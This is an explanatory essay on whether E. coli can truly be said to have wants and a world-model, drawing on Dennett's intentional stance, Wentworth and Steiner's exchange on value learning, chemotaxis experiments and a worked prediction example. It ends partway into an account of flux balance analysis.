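# Whether E. coli has wants and a picture of its world, or is only described as if it had

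## What is being asked about E. coli?

*Escherichia coli* (E. coli) is a rod-shaped bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long that lives in the gut of humans and other warm-blooded animals. It is a single cell with roughly 4,400 genes and no nervous system. It is among the organisms biologists know best, and they routinely describe it in words otherwise used for animals and people. They say that it "senses" its surroundings, "prefers" glucose to lactose, and "decides" whether to swim on or turn. These descriptions may report facts about the cell that would hold even if nobody had ever described it, or they may only be a convenient way to model very complicated chemistry. If they are only a way to model it, we still have to ask how much predictive accuracy we lose by speaking of wants.

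Swimming is the usual example. If someone drops sugar into a dish of E. coli, the sugar spreads, becoming less concentrated with distance, and the cells soon gather around it. Biologists call this chemotaxis, movement guided by chemical concentrations. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the theory of agency, describes the rule behind it in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises; when it falls, the cell stops, tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random direction. The rule includes neither food nor a wish for food. Yet saying "it is looking for food" is enough to tell a listener roughly where the cells will end up.

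### The vocabulary

"It is looking for food" is a simple agential model of E. coli. An agential model predicts what a system will do by attributing goals and beliefs to it and assuming that it acts on them. Here, a want is a goal or preference that an agential model attributes to a system. We can talk about E. coli's wants in this sense without deciding whether they are more than part of a model.

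An organism's ontology is the set of kinds of things it distinguishes or models in its surroundings. For E. coli, the candidates include "food" and the more modest "rising aspartate" (aspartate is an amino acid that the cells swim toward). A world-model is an internal state or process that stands for conditions outside the system and changes with the evidence. A policy is the full rule linking what a system has sensed to what it does next. The swim-or-tumble rule is part of E. coli's policy, and one can write it down without mentioning wants or beliefs.

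Wants become mathematical as a utility function, which Arbital's *Standard agent properties* defines as a mapping from events or states of the world to numbers. A mere ranking of outcomes will not do, because the agent has to combine its preferences with probabilities. In the textbook picture the agent gives each possible state s of its surroundings a probability P(s), in the light of what it has sensed so far, and then picks the action a for which this sum is largest:

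EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(s, a)

Here U(s, a) is the value of what follows if the agent does a when the world is in state s. P represents the agent's beliefs and U its wants. An outside observer sees only the policy they produce, and different combinations of beliefs and wants can produce the same policy. Suppose a model assigns a cell a probability of 0.8 that the water ahead is richer in sugar. It assigns swimming on a value of +1 if the water is richer and −1 if it is poorer, and tumbling a value of 0. The expected value of swimming on is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the modelled cell swims on. A rival model sets the probability at 0.5 and the values of swimming on at +1.6 and −0.4. The expected value is again 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

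One of these imaginary cells is confident and weighs gains and losses equally, while the other is unsure and cares more about the gain. They behave identically, and will continue to as evidence arrives if the evidence has the same likelihoods in both models, because updating then multiplies the matching terms of both sums in the same proportions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several ascriptions fit all the evidence equally well. The numbers are invented, but however long we watched the cell swim, we couldn't tell which of the two models to prefer.

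### Dennett's three stances

The most influential account of what people are doing when they ascribe wants comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies of prediction and calls them stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance ignores the physical details and relies on what the thing is built, or has evolved, to do. Almost anybody can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (Pump the clock full of liquid helium, Dennett remarks, and you are back to physics.)

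Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to desire, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, they might predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it "knows" it could then lose a rook and does not "want" to.

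All three stances work on E. coli, up to a point. A biochemist can take the physical stance and follow the phosphate groups on the cell's signalling proteins. A physiologist can take the design stance, say that the receptors and motors evolved to bring the cell to nutrients, and predict that they will. Anyone can take the intentional stance and say that the cell wants sugar and believes the sugar is ahead.

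Dennett does more than recommend the strategy. He holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is no deeper fact about believing. The obvious worry is that this makes everything a believer, and Dennett raises it himself with the example of a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. He rules the lectern out because the description yields no prediction that we did not already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit. E. coli is at least a better candidate, because someone who knew only that it seeks sugar would do better than chance at predicting where to find it tomorrow.

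### From the microscope slide to the exchange of 2019

Wentworth came to the question from biology. On AXRP, he says biologists kept describing E. coli as collecting information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they wrote down were systems of equations for changing concentrations, sometimes with a feedback loop. He says nobody had a way to recover the goals and world-model from the equations. In *Embedded Agency*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, he imagines a complete physical model of the bacterium, including every gene and reaction, that predicts the result of every experiment. Presumably one could extract the cell's world-model and utility function from it, but he asks which equations one would solve to do so. A professor of computational biology he used to work with answered that this was the entire problem of biology.

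Much depends on the word "presumably" here, and a reader objected under the post that Wentworth's talk of cells "approximating" ideal reasoning was loose enough to mislead. Wentworth had already met a case in which the presumption failed. Certain theorems appear to show that a trading system from which nobody can extract free money must act as if it maximised some expected utility. Financial markets are notoriously hard to exploit, so he looked for a market's utility function and found that in general there is none. The exchange rate a market will accept between two stocks depends on the path of earlier trades, because those trades shift wealth among traders with different tastes. So a system can look much like an agent without having a single utility function.

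He first focused on E. coli in "The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment", dated 16 December 2018 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2018), a site that mirrors LessWrong. The post is a thought experiment for people who have a plan for making an artificial intelligence serve human values. He asks them to put some E. coli under a microscope and zoom in until four or five cells are in view. He then asks them to play the role of the vastly more capable AI and use their own method to satisfy the values of those particular cells.

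Wentworth anticipates three responses. The first is that the cells simply want to reproduce as fast as possible. He replies that natural selection favoured reproduction, but the cell carries a fixed approximation to it that evolved in particular environments. The task is to serve that approximation, even in new environments. The second response is that the cells have no consistent values and only execute a few simple algorithms, to which he replies that humans have no consistent values either. The third is that bacteria cannot learn or reflect, and he answers that humans will run into the same limit once the computation gets large enough.

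Some readers rejected the set-up. One held that a function from systems to desires should return no result when its input is a bacterium. Another asked whether the values at stake were those of each cell or those of the small population on the slide, since the two would differ. The most developed objection was that a human can consider slightly wiser versions of herself and say which she would trust to decide what she really values, and those versions could do the same in turn, whereas with E. coli this process cannot even start. This seems right, and it limits what the test can show about methods that rely on human reflection, but it does not resolve the puzzle about the cell.

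Wentworth returned to E. coli ten months later in "Characterizing Real-World Agents as a Research Meta-Strategy", which GreaterWrong (2019) lists under 8 October 2019. He proposed studying systems that already look like agents, trying the existing mathematics of agency on them, and fixing the mathematics wherever it failed, as it had with markets. He argued that aligning an AI with people is largely a matter of characterising what humans want and how they categorise the world, so characterising "the wants and ontology of an e-coli" looked like a natural stepping-stone.

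Charlie Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently on value learning, which *the artificial intentional stance* defines as the project of getting an AI to know what humans want. Drawing on Dennett, he argued that there is no such thing as *the* wants and *the* ontology of E. coli. In his view, people ascribe wants and world-modelling to it because that is a convenient way to think about a complicated world, and different ascriptions may have different advantages, with none clearly best. He added that a model has to give up predictive accuracy to contain anything worth calling a value.

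Wentworth agreed that abstraction discards information but disagreed about nearly everything else. He argued that some systems implement a particular probabilistic world-model and others do not, and that this distinction is completely unambiguous and still holds under approximation. He concluded that we can, at least sometimes, say objectively that a system models the world using a particular ontology. He also expected the structure of the physical world to make a few levels of description natural for any observer.

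Each man wrote two comments in the exchange. Neither persuaded the other, partly because they were answering several questions at once.

### Truth, uniqueness and the observer

The question of truth is whether any ascription of a want to E. coli is true. The reader who wanted the function to return no result was answering no to this question. The question of uniqueness is whether one of the ascriptions that work is best, which is what Steiner's complaint about "the" amounts to. A third question is whether the right answer depends on what the observer is trying to do. People tend to confuse these questions, as though an ascription could be true only if it had no equal, or as though everything depended on the observer if no single ascription were best.

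A description in terms of wants and beliefs can predict what a thing does without settling what it wants or believes. Suppose a thermostat on the wall of a cold room is set to 20 degrees. If we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, we can predict that the boiler will come on, and it does. By Dennett's standard, the description is true. If someone then holds a lit match under the thermostat, the boiler goes off and the room stays cold. Perhaps the thermostat still wants a warm room and now has a false belief about it. Or perhaps it only ever wanted its own sensor at 20 degrees, and correctly believes that the sensor is now hotter than that. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, with or without the match.

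Dennett's rules of ascription do not obviously settle whether the thermostat's wants concern its sensor or the room. He tells us to ascribe mostly true beliefs, which favours the sensor, but also the desires a system ought to have given its purpose, which favours the room, since people buy thermostats to control the temperature of a room. He goes further, pointing out that the same mechanism, connected to other devices, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner states have little to do with heat except through what an installer happened to connect it to. One can therefore accept that it is true that the thermostat wants the room warmer and still deny that this is the single best description.

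Whether the observer's purposes matter is still an open question. A householder will find the room model more useful and a repairman the sensor model, so their choice reflects their interests, though how well each model predicts does not depend on those interests. Dennett insists that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". He allows that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good and better than any others, and he considers such a tie a matter of fact too.

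Dennett also thinks that ties between equally good readings become rarer as systems become richer. If the thermostat is given an eye, an ear, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, fewer and fewer readings will fit it, until in practice, though never in principle, only one is left. He considers it a negligible worry that radically different readings of a human being could be equally good. E. coli has only a handful of receptor types and two ways of moving, which makes it much closer to the thermostat, so on Dennett's reasoning we should expect several readings to fit it equally well.

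Steiner holds that ascriptions to E. coli can be useful, that none need be best, and that the choice among them depends on what one wants a model for. Wentworth disagrees that there need be no best description and that the choice depends on the observer, but in the exchange he claims only that it can be objective which world-model a system implements. That covers E. coli's ontology but not yet its wants. On wants, he told Steiner only that he expected the natural level of description for humans to have wants built into it. For the bacterium, he had the presumption in *Embedded Agency* that there is a utility function somewhere inside it, and he hoped to find it by examining the cell's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

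## What is E. coli pursuing when it swims?

Anyone who says that E. coli wants something when it swims has to say what. The cell swims toward some chemicals that cannot feed it and ignores others that can, which is a problem for the usual answer, food. Biologists know in unusual detail which chemicals it responds to and how, so we can compare several possible wants and look for experiments that distinguish between them.

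### Runs and tumbles

E. coli swims by turning several long filaments called flagella, each with its own rotary motor at the cell's surface. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments wind together behind the cell and push it forward. Biologists call this a run. When even one motor reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then starts its next run in a new direction.

In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured how E. coli swims, using a microscope Berg had built to follow a single cell. The microscope moved the sample in three dimensions to keep the cell in view, and the record of those movements gave the cell's path. In a uniform liquid, the average run lasted 0.86 seconds and the average tumble 0.14 seconds. A tumble turned the cell by 68 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for completely random turns, so the cell kept some of its old heading. In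 a gradient of the amino acid aspartate or serine, runs that happened to go up the gradient lasted longer, while runs down it were about as long as runs with no gradient.

The cell therefore never steers. It can't even hold a straight course, because collisions with water molecules keep knocking it off its heading, as the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* points out. It drifts toward the attractant only because its runs in that direction last longer than its runs away from it. Wentworth's version of the rule, in which the cell stops and tumbles when the concentration falls, correctly predicts where the cell ends up but is slightly too simple. In a gentle gradient, a cell going the wrong way tumbles about as often as it would with no gradient.

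To lengthen its uphill runs, the cell must detect that it is going uphill. It can do this by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. Comparing the concentrations at its front and back would not work. Berg (1988) explains that a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so every direction would seem uphill.

In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) rapidly mixed *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of E. coli, from one uniform concentration of attractant into another. The concentration changed over time, but it did not increase in any direction within the new liquid. The cells tumbled after a sudden drop in concentration and swam smoothly, with fewer tumbles than normal, after a sudden rise. In both cases they gradually returned to their usual pattern. Adding attractant to the water around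 a bacterium is therefore enough to make it behave as though it were approaching food.

### From receptor to motor

The system has five kinds of receptor in the cell's inner membrane, six proteins inside the cell, and four helper proteins that catch certain molecules just outside the membrane and present them to a receptor (Hazelbauer 2012). The receptor Tsr binds serine and Tar binds aspartate. With the helpers, Tar also detects the sugar maltose, Trg detects galactose and ribose, and Tap detects dipeptides (pairs of linked amino acids). The fifth receptor, Aer, works differently, as described below.

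CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins), sits at the inner end of each receptor. CheA attaches a phosphate to itself and passes it on to a small protein called CheY. Phosphorylated CheY drifts through the cell and reaches a motor in about a tenth of a second. When enough copies bind to the motor, it reverses and the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY, so the level of phosphorylated CheY falls quickly whenever CheA slows down.

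When an attractant binds to its receptor, as aspartate does to Tar, the receptor changes shape and CheA becomes less active. Less phosphorylated CheY then reaches the motors, so a tumble becomes less likely and the run continues. Repellents have the opposite effect. The system also amplifies small changes. *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*, an illustrated essay on chemotaxis, quotes an estimate that a 2% change in how many receptors are occupied can change the output at the motors by 100%.

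### A memory of about four seconds

With nothing else in the circuit, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble, because its receptors would always be full. Two slower enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors and CheB removes them. Each added methyl group makes a receptor better at switching CheA on, which offsets the effect of the bound attractant. CheR works mainly on inactive receptors and CheB mainly on active ones. In a simplified model, let *a* be the fraction of receptors that are active and *m* the average number of methyl groups on each. Then

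dm/dt = r(1 − a) − b·a

where r and b are the working rates of CheR and CheB. The number of methyl groups stops changing when a = r/(r + b), and the concentration of attractant does not appear in that expression. Suppose r is 1 and b is 2, so that a third of the receptors are active at rest. A burst of aspartate then pushes the active fraction down to 0.1. CheR now adds methyl groups at a rate of 0.9 while CheB removes them at 0.2, and the total climbs until a third of the receptors are active again. The cell is back to its normal tumbling, at any background concentration over a very wide range.

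Receptor methylation takes seconds to adjust, and this delay gives the cell its memory. The attractant bound to the receptors reflects the current concentration, the methyl groups reflect the concentration a little earlier, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two.

Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured the delay in 1986. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole body and observers could see its direction, and released brief pulses of attractant beside them. From the responses they worked out how much weight a cell gives to each moment of its recent past. The last second counts positively and the three seconds before it count negatively. If the concentration is rising by one unit per second, the average over the last second is two units higher than the average over the three seconds before it, and the cell keeps running.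 In a steady concentration the difference is zero, however high the concentration is. Mutants without CheR and CheB weighted the last second almost normally but did not compare it with the earlier seconds, which is strong evidence that the methyl groups are the memory.

In an earlier experiment, described in Block's 1983 thesis, *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria*, the concentration around such cells rose exponentially, which makes the number of occupied receptors rise at a steady rate. The motors shifted toward counterclockwise rotation by a fixed amount that depended on how steep the rise was. Although the cells were fixed to glass, they behaved as if they were swimming toward something.

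On AXRP, Wentworth explains the logic of this correctly but gets the chemistry wrong. He says the cell attaches phosphate groups to its sensor when it meets sugar, and that their number returns to baseline if the concentration stays high. The groups on the receptor are methyl groups. CheA passes phosphate to CheY, which carries less of it when attractant arrives. If the concentration stays high, CheA's activity returns to baseline, but the extra methyl groups stay on the receptor, which allows them to record the recent past.

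### Four things it might want

An E. coli cell climbing a gradient of aspartate gets at least four things, and an agential model could treat any of them as the goal. The first is a receptor signal. In a model with this goal, the cell wants CheA's activity below its resting level, whatever lowers it. The second is particular molecules, such as aspartate, serine and galactose. The third is usable energy to power its motors and chemistry. The fourth is growth, meaning more cell material and eventually division into two cells.

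These wants are usually satisfied together. Aspartate binds to Tar, CheA slows down, the cell eats the aspartate, and the energy and material go into growth. To choose between the wants, we need cases in which some are satisfied and others are not. We will also assume for now that the cell is never wrong about what lies ahead, because any behaviour can be made to fit any want by attributing a suitable false belief to the cell. We will drop that assumption at the end.

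### Attractants that do not feed the cell

Julius Adler, who began the modern study of bacterial chemotaxis, ran the decisive test in 1969. He dipped a fine glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of bacteria, waited about an hour and counted the cells that had swum in. Galactose attracted mutants that could not metabolise it, and chemicals of similar shape attracted cells that could not use them. Cells did not need to take a chemical in to be attracted to it, and they were still attracted when the liquid already contained another chemical they could live on. However, some chemicals that the cells metabolise readily did not attract them.

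Amino acids gave similar results. *Chemotaxis Toward Amino Acids in Escherichia coli* (Mesibov and Adler, 1972) reported that nine of them attracted the cells and many others did not. It also reported that the cells swam toward two synthetic relatives of amino acids that they can barely oxidise. Methyl-aspartate, a modified aspartate that the cell cannot use as food, has since become a standard laboratory attractant. Block used it to make his immobilised cells "climb".

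E. coli swims toward methyl-aspartate, even though the chemical neither gives it energy nor helps it grow. So if the cell is pursuing energy or growth when it follows such chemicals, it is making a mistake.

We can still say that E. coli wants particular molecules, but only if we add methyl-aspartate, which is not aspartate, to the list of what it wants, along with every other decoy that works. The list then amounts to "whatever affects the receptors", which is equivalent to saying that the cell wants the receptor signal. The list is also still growing. Shah, Xu and Sourjik (2025), in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*, found that E. coli senses a class of chemicals, related to the building blocks of DNA, that it was not previously known to respond to. They remark that the full range of stimuli is still unknown even for this species, the most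 studied of all.

### Swimming toward energy

Some of E. coli's swimming does depend on its energy supply, so Adler's results don't let us drop energy from the explanation altogether. The four receptors that recognise molecules outside the cell make up about 90% of all its receptors. Aer, by contrast, holds a compound that gains and loses electrons as the cell respires, and so responds to conditions inside the cell. Tsr, the serine receptor, also responds to the cell's energy state, by a mechanism biologists understand less well. Mutants that lack both Aer and Tsr no longer gather where oxygen is available. Swimming guided by the cell's energy state is called energy taxis, and Alexandre's *Coupling metabolism and chemotaxis-dependent behaviours by energy taxis receptors* reviews the receptors behind it in bacteria generally.

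In 1997 Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that E. coli swims toward glycerol, a carbon source, at low concentrations, but only if the cells can metabolise it. When the liquid already contained lactate, another fuel, adding glycerol neither raised the cells' energy level nor attracted them. Galactose, by contrast, had attracted both cells that could not use it and cells that had another fuel.

So a want for glycerol as such can't explain the result, because the same molecule attracts the cell or leaves it indifferent depending on what it would add to the energy supply. A want for energy explains this result but not the response to methyl-aspartate. An explanation of both has to either give the cell at least two wants or use the receptor signal instead. The signal explains both because Aer and Tsr act on the motors through CheA, like the other receptors.

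I don't think this is much evidence that the cell wants CheA less active, though, because changes in CheA's activity cause the changes in its swimming. It is rather like saying that someone who reaches for a sandwich wants certain muscles in her arm to contract. That description would fit everything she does with her arm without showing that she is hungry.

### Attractant and repellent together

In 1974, Adler and Wung-Wai Tso gave E. coli an attractant and a repellent at the same time. The cells swam toward the mixture or away from it depending on which of the two was present at the more effective concentration. Adler and Tso called this "decision"-making in their title, with the quotation marks around "decision". They concluded that the cell adds up the opposing signals and that the sum controls the flagella. Later chemistry supports this conclusion, since receptors of different kinds sit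 together in mixed clusters and act jointly on CheA.

This result shows that E. coli doesn't always put avoiding danger before feeding. It doesn't by itself rule out any of the four wants. But if the cell wants particular molecules, it must value them all on a common scale, and any model must specify how much each one counts relative to the others. These relative values can change. As a culture becomes crowded, its cells carry more Tar relative to Tsr, which shifts their preference away from serine and toward aspartate.

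If the cell wanted growth, the weight it gives each chemical should match how much that chemical helps or harms it. To some extent it does. Yang, Pollard and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between chemotaxis and consumption of amino acids in bacteria*, found that valine and leucine repel E. coli, and that a millimolar concentration of either slows its growth. *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion*, a 2024 review, reports that protocatechuic acid attracts the cells at low concentrations and repels them at high ones, where it inhibits growth. But tryptophan also repels them, although it did not clearly slow growth and can serve as a source of nitrogen. Serine and cysteine are two of the strongest attractants, even though both slow growth at a millimolar concentration.

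Serine and cysteine also pose a problem for the idea that E. coli wants its receptors to keep CheA suppressed. According to *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2014), the methyl groups fail to bring the receptors fully back to their resting state once either amino acid goes above about 0.1 millimolar, which is also roughly where growth begins to suffer. CheA then stays suppressed and the cells swim almost without tumbling. If they wanted CheA suppressed, we would expect them to collect there. They don't, because a cell that hardly ever tumbles cannot follow a gradient and swims out as readily as it swam in. We could still say that the cell wants CheA to be falling below its resting level at this moment and is indifferent to places where it stays low, but that nearly restates the run-and-tumble rule.

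### What it swims toward and what it eats

The experiments with decoys show that a chemical can attract E. coli without nourishing it. They do not show how often this happens with chemicals the cell might actually meet. Even if attraction misleads the cell in the laboratory, it might still usually lead it to food in the gut. Yang and colleagues compared attraction with consumption for all 20 of the amino acids that make up proteins. To measure attraction, they attached fluorescent labels to CheY and CheZ, whose combined light depends on how active CheA is, and found the concentration of each amino acid that gave half the maximum response. To measure consumption, they grew E. coli on an equal mixture of all 20 and tracked how fast each one disappeared.

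| Amino acid | Effect on the chemotaxis system (concentration for half the response) | Consumption from the mixture, with oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartate, serine, cysteine | Attract (below 10 micromolar) | Early in growth |
| Glutamate | Attracts (10 to 100 micromolar) | Late in growth |
| Alanine | Attracts (10 to 100 micromolar) | Only after growth has levelled off |
| Asparagine | Attracts (10 to 100 micromolar) | Not consumed |
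| Glycine | Attracts (above 100 micromolar) | Late in growth |
| Glutamine | Does not attract | Late in growth |
| Leucine, valine | Repel (roughly 100 to 3,000 micromolar) | Not consumed |

The prediction that E. coli swims toward exactly those amino acids it eats is right for 17 of the 19 whose consumption could be measured, counting only the strong attractants and the ones the cells consumed efficiently. It is wrong for asparagine and glutamine, and tryptophan is left out because its consumption could not be measured. By the same count, predicting that none of the 19 attracts E. coli would be right for 12. Yang and colleagues also found that the cells tend to consume the stronger attractants first, though this correlation rests on only six amino acids, and alanine fits it poorly.

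Swimming toward asparagine is useful in the gut, where there is little oxygen, because E. coli consumes it quickly without oxygen. But Yang and colleagues note that the receptors fix which amino acids attract the cell, largely independently of what the rest of the cell is doing, so even a cell with plenty of oxygen responds to asparagine. The lack of attraction to glutamine is harder to explain, because the cells consume it with or without other sources of carbon and nitrogen.

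The same guess does badly for *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium with a similar chemotaxis system. It consumes much the same amino acids as E. coli, but 18 of the 20 attract it. Leucine, isoleucine and valine are strong attractants that it did not metabolise at all in these experiments, while arginine, which it consumes quickly, hardly attracts it. By the same count, again leaving out tryptophan, the guess is right for only 9 of 19. Yang and colleagues suggest that *B. subtilis* uses amino acids as general signs of good places, such as plant roots, rather than as food. So we could not have inferred from the general design of bacterial chemotaxis that E. coli would be attracted to what it eats.

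Amino acids are only part of E. coli's diet. In *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis*, Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022) stress that certain amino acids of low nutritional value attract E. coli more strongly than any sugar, and that some compounds that support fast growth do not attract it. They call this puzzling if chemotaxis is only a way of finding food.

### Whose growth?

Another problem with saying that E. coli pursues growth is that swimming slows growth. E. coli devotes 2 to 4% of its protein to swimming and chemotaxis, which it could otherwise use to grow faster. Keegstra and colleagues describe a competition between normal cells and mutants that could neither swim nor respond to chemicals. In a well-mixed liquid, where there are no gradients to follow, the mutants won on every food. When the experimenters added a bead that slowly released amino acids, the normal cells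 won, but only on foods that supported slow growth, with a doubling time longer than about 70 minutes. On richer foods the mutants still won. Normal cells make fewer flagella on rich food, but they still make some.

A cell that cared only about its own growth, and was never wrong, would have stopped. Keegstra and colleagues consider whether the cells are preparing for worse times. They also report experiments in which swimming benefits the colony. When researchers mixed a little serine or aspartate into a soft gel that already contained glucose or glycerol, colonies of E. coli spread through it twice as fast. In a flask, the same amino acids speed up growth on glucose by only 10 to 20%. The cells at the edge of the colony consume the amino acid, which creates a gradient that guides them into fresh territory as they swim up it. Their descendants settle behind them and grow mostly on the glucose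 or glycerol.

We can still say that E. coli wants growth if we mean the colony's growth. Here it would matter whether Wentworth's thought experiment is about the single cell or the population, because a cell at the front that swims on into empty gel helps the colony but may gain little itself.

### Was it fooled?

Suppose a cell has climbed a gradient of methyl-aspartate, which it cannot use as food, and is starving at the top. One biologist says that it wanted food and mistook the methyl-aspartate for it. Another says that it wanted the receptor signal and got it. The rule that the cell is never wrong excluded the first description. We can now drop that rule, which makes the first description acceptable. It also has the advantage of explaining why the cell has a receptor that fits aspartate so well.

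No swimming experiment can distinguish these two descriptions if the supposed belief depends on the cell's history in a fixed way. Anything an experimenter puts in the water affects the swimming only by changing the cell's receptors or its internal state. Call the history of those changes h. In the food model, h gives the cell some probability that there is food ahead, and the cell picks the action a with the highest expected value, V(h, a), calculated by the textbook sum with "food" and "no food" as the two possible states. A signal model can use the same V(h, a) as the value the cell places on doing a after history h, without referring to food. The cell then chooses the same action after every possible history in both models, so they predict the same swimming in every possible experiment, including those with decoys. This is the same kind of tie as the one between the confident cell and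 the unsure cell, except that the models now differ over what the cell wants as well as how strongly it wants it.

We can distinguish the food model from its rival if we add the assumption that anything that wants food and can learn from experience should lose interest in a decoy that keeps failing to feed it. One could put E. coli in repeated gradients of methyl-aspartate, with nothing to eat at the top, and see whether it stops climbing. I expect it would keep climbing as long as it had the energy to swim. Its receptors determine what attracts it, and the memory in its methyl groups lasts only seconds and records concentration, not whether the last climb led to food. If the cells did keep climbing, we could reject the claim that they want food and learn where to find it, but not the claim that they want food and hold a belief about methyl-aspartate that no experience can change.

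One result looks like learning. Mesibov and Adler found that E. coli grown in a medium containing proline, another amino acid, was attracted to proline, whereas cells grown without it were not. Growing on proline may make the cells produce the enzymes that break it down, so that proline then raises their energy level and they respond to it as they do to glycerol. This explanation is more likely than that the cells had learned that proline is food. Even so, we would have expected something like this result from the food model but not from the signal model.

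The two models therefore predict equally well once we know everything about the receptors, but they differ in what they let us predict before we have examined them. A biologist who thinks E. coli pursues food can predict at once whether it will swim toward a new nutrient, and for amino acids she will usually be right. If she thinks it pursues the signal, she has to measure the response first.

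## Which goal predicts E. coli best, and how much does it predict?

The guess that E. coli swims toward the amino acids it eats was right for 17 of 19. But there is reason not to expect a want to predict behavior this well in general, if Steiner is right that a model has to give up predictive accuracy to contain anything worth calling a value. He concluded that a model that treats a complicated system as an agent will predict only a small part of what the system does, and may predict even that part badly.

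Steiner used himself as the example. Treating him as an agent gives an observer some idea of what he wants, but hardly helps them predict the text he is typing. He wrote that the model is remarkably bad as a pure predictor, and that it comes at least as much from common sense as from watching him.

But his next word is about the hardest thing we could ask the model to predict. A reader who knows that he wants to change Wentworth's mind can't guess the word, but can be fairly sure that the comment won't turn into a recipe. So how much predictive accuracy we lose by speaking of wants may depend on what we are trying to predict. We can calculate how much it depends on this for a very simple cell.

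### A cell on a line

Imagine a cell that lives on a line and moves one unit per step, with food more than 10,000 units away in one direction. All the numbers here are invented. At each step the cell tumbles with probability 0.05 if it is moving toward the food and 0.15 if it is moving away. A tumble picks one of the two directions at random, so half of all tumbles leave the cell on its old course. It therefore reverses with probability 0.025 per step when moving toward the food and 0.075 when moving away. Over a long time the two kinds of reversal must balance. If p is the fraction of steps that the cell takes toward the food, then

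0.025 × p = 0.075 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.75.

Two people now try to predict whether the cell will tumble on the next step. The first doesn't know where the food is and knows only the overall rate of tumbling, which is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.075. The second knows that the cell is after the food and can see whether it is heading that way. Information theory measures their uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability q, the uncertainty is

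H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first person's uncertainty is H(0.075) = 0.384 bits. The second person's is H(0.05) = 0.286 bits three quarters of the time and H(0.15) = 0.610 bits the rest of the time, an average of 0.367. Knowing the goal has removed 0.017 bits, a little over 4% of the uncertainty. So far Steiner is right.

Next, they predict where the cell will be after 10,000 steps. It gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 units per step on average, so it should end up about 5,000 units nearer the food. A single step (+1 or −1) has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Successive steps tend to go the same way, with a correlation of 1 − 0.025 − 0.075 = 0.9, which multiplies the long-run variance by (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19. The variance after 10,000 steps is therefore about 10,000 × 0.75 × 19 = 142,500, which gives a standard deviation of about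 380 units.

The person who knows the goal and the two tumble rates predicts 5,000 units, give or take 380. The person who assumes a tumble rate of 0.075 in both directions predicts no net movement, give or take about 510, and is wrong by nearly ten times that margin. The bias toward food is hard to detect in any one step, but its total effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

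The figure of 5,000 does not follow from the want alone, however. In a strict goal model, the cell wants the food, knows where it is and acts accordingly, so it never tumbles when moving toward the food and always tumbles when moving away. The first uphill tumble refutes this model, and there is a 99% chance of seeing one within 100 uphill steps. In the long run the model is wrong on a quarter of all steps (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.25), whereas always predicting "no tumble" would be wrong on only 7.5%. The model gets the direction of travel right but overestimates the distance, predicting that the cell will cover almost the full 10,000 units.

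The usual repair is to add noise, so that the cell often does what it values more but sometimes doesn't. In a common version, the natural logarithm of the odds of running rather than tumbling equals the difference in value between the two. The odds are 19 to 1 when the cell is moving toward food, so the difference is 2.94, and 17 to 3 when it is moving away, so the difference is 1.73. We can reproduce both by giving the cell a dislike of tumbling worth about 2.34 and a liking for getting nearer to food worth about 0.60, which adds to the value of running when the cell is moving toward food and subtracts from it when the cell is moving away.

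This model now predicts exactly as well as the mechanical rule, but only because it is the same rule. It uses two numbers to describe two tumble rates, which anyone could have written down without mentioning food. A model that gives E. coli a want should count as predictive only if it correctly predicts more facts than we needed to fit it.

### Predicting a metabolism from a goal

Swimming is a poor place to apply that standard, because a swimming cell can do only two things. Metabolism gives the cell far more options, since roughly a thousand reactions turn nutrients into energy and cell material, and the cell can divide the flow of material among them in an enormous number of ways. Biologists have written rival goals for this flow as formulas and compared their predictions with measurements.

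The method is flux balance analysis. A flux is the rate at which a reaction runs. The modeller lists the reactions and what each one uses and makes, and assumes a steady state, in which the cell makes each intermediate substance exactly as fast as it uses it up. She then adds limits, such as how much glucose the cell can take in, and picks an objective function, a quantity that the cell supposedly maximises or minimises. Within these limits, a computer finds the list of fluxes **x** that makes **c**·**x** as large as possible while **Sx** = 0, where **S** is a table of what each reaction makes and uses and **c** lists the weight of each flux in the goal. The usual goal is growth, represented by an extra reaction that combines amino acids, fats and other building blocks in the proportions found in real cells.

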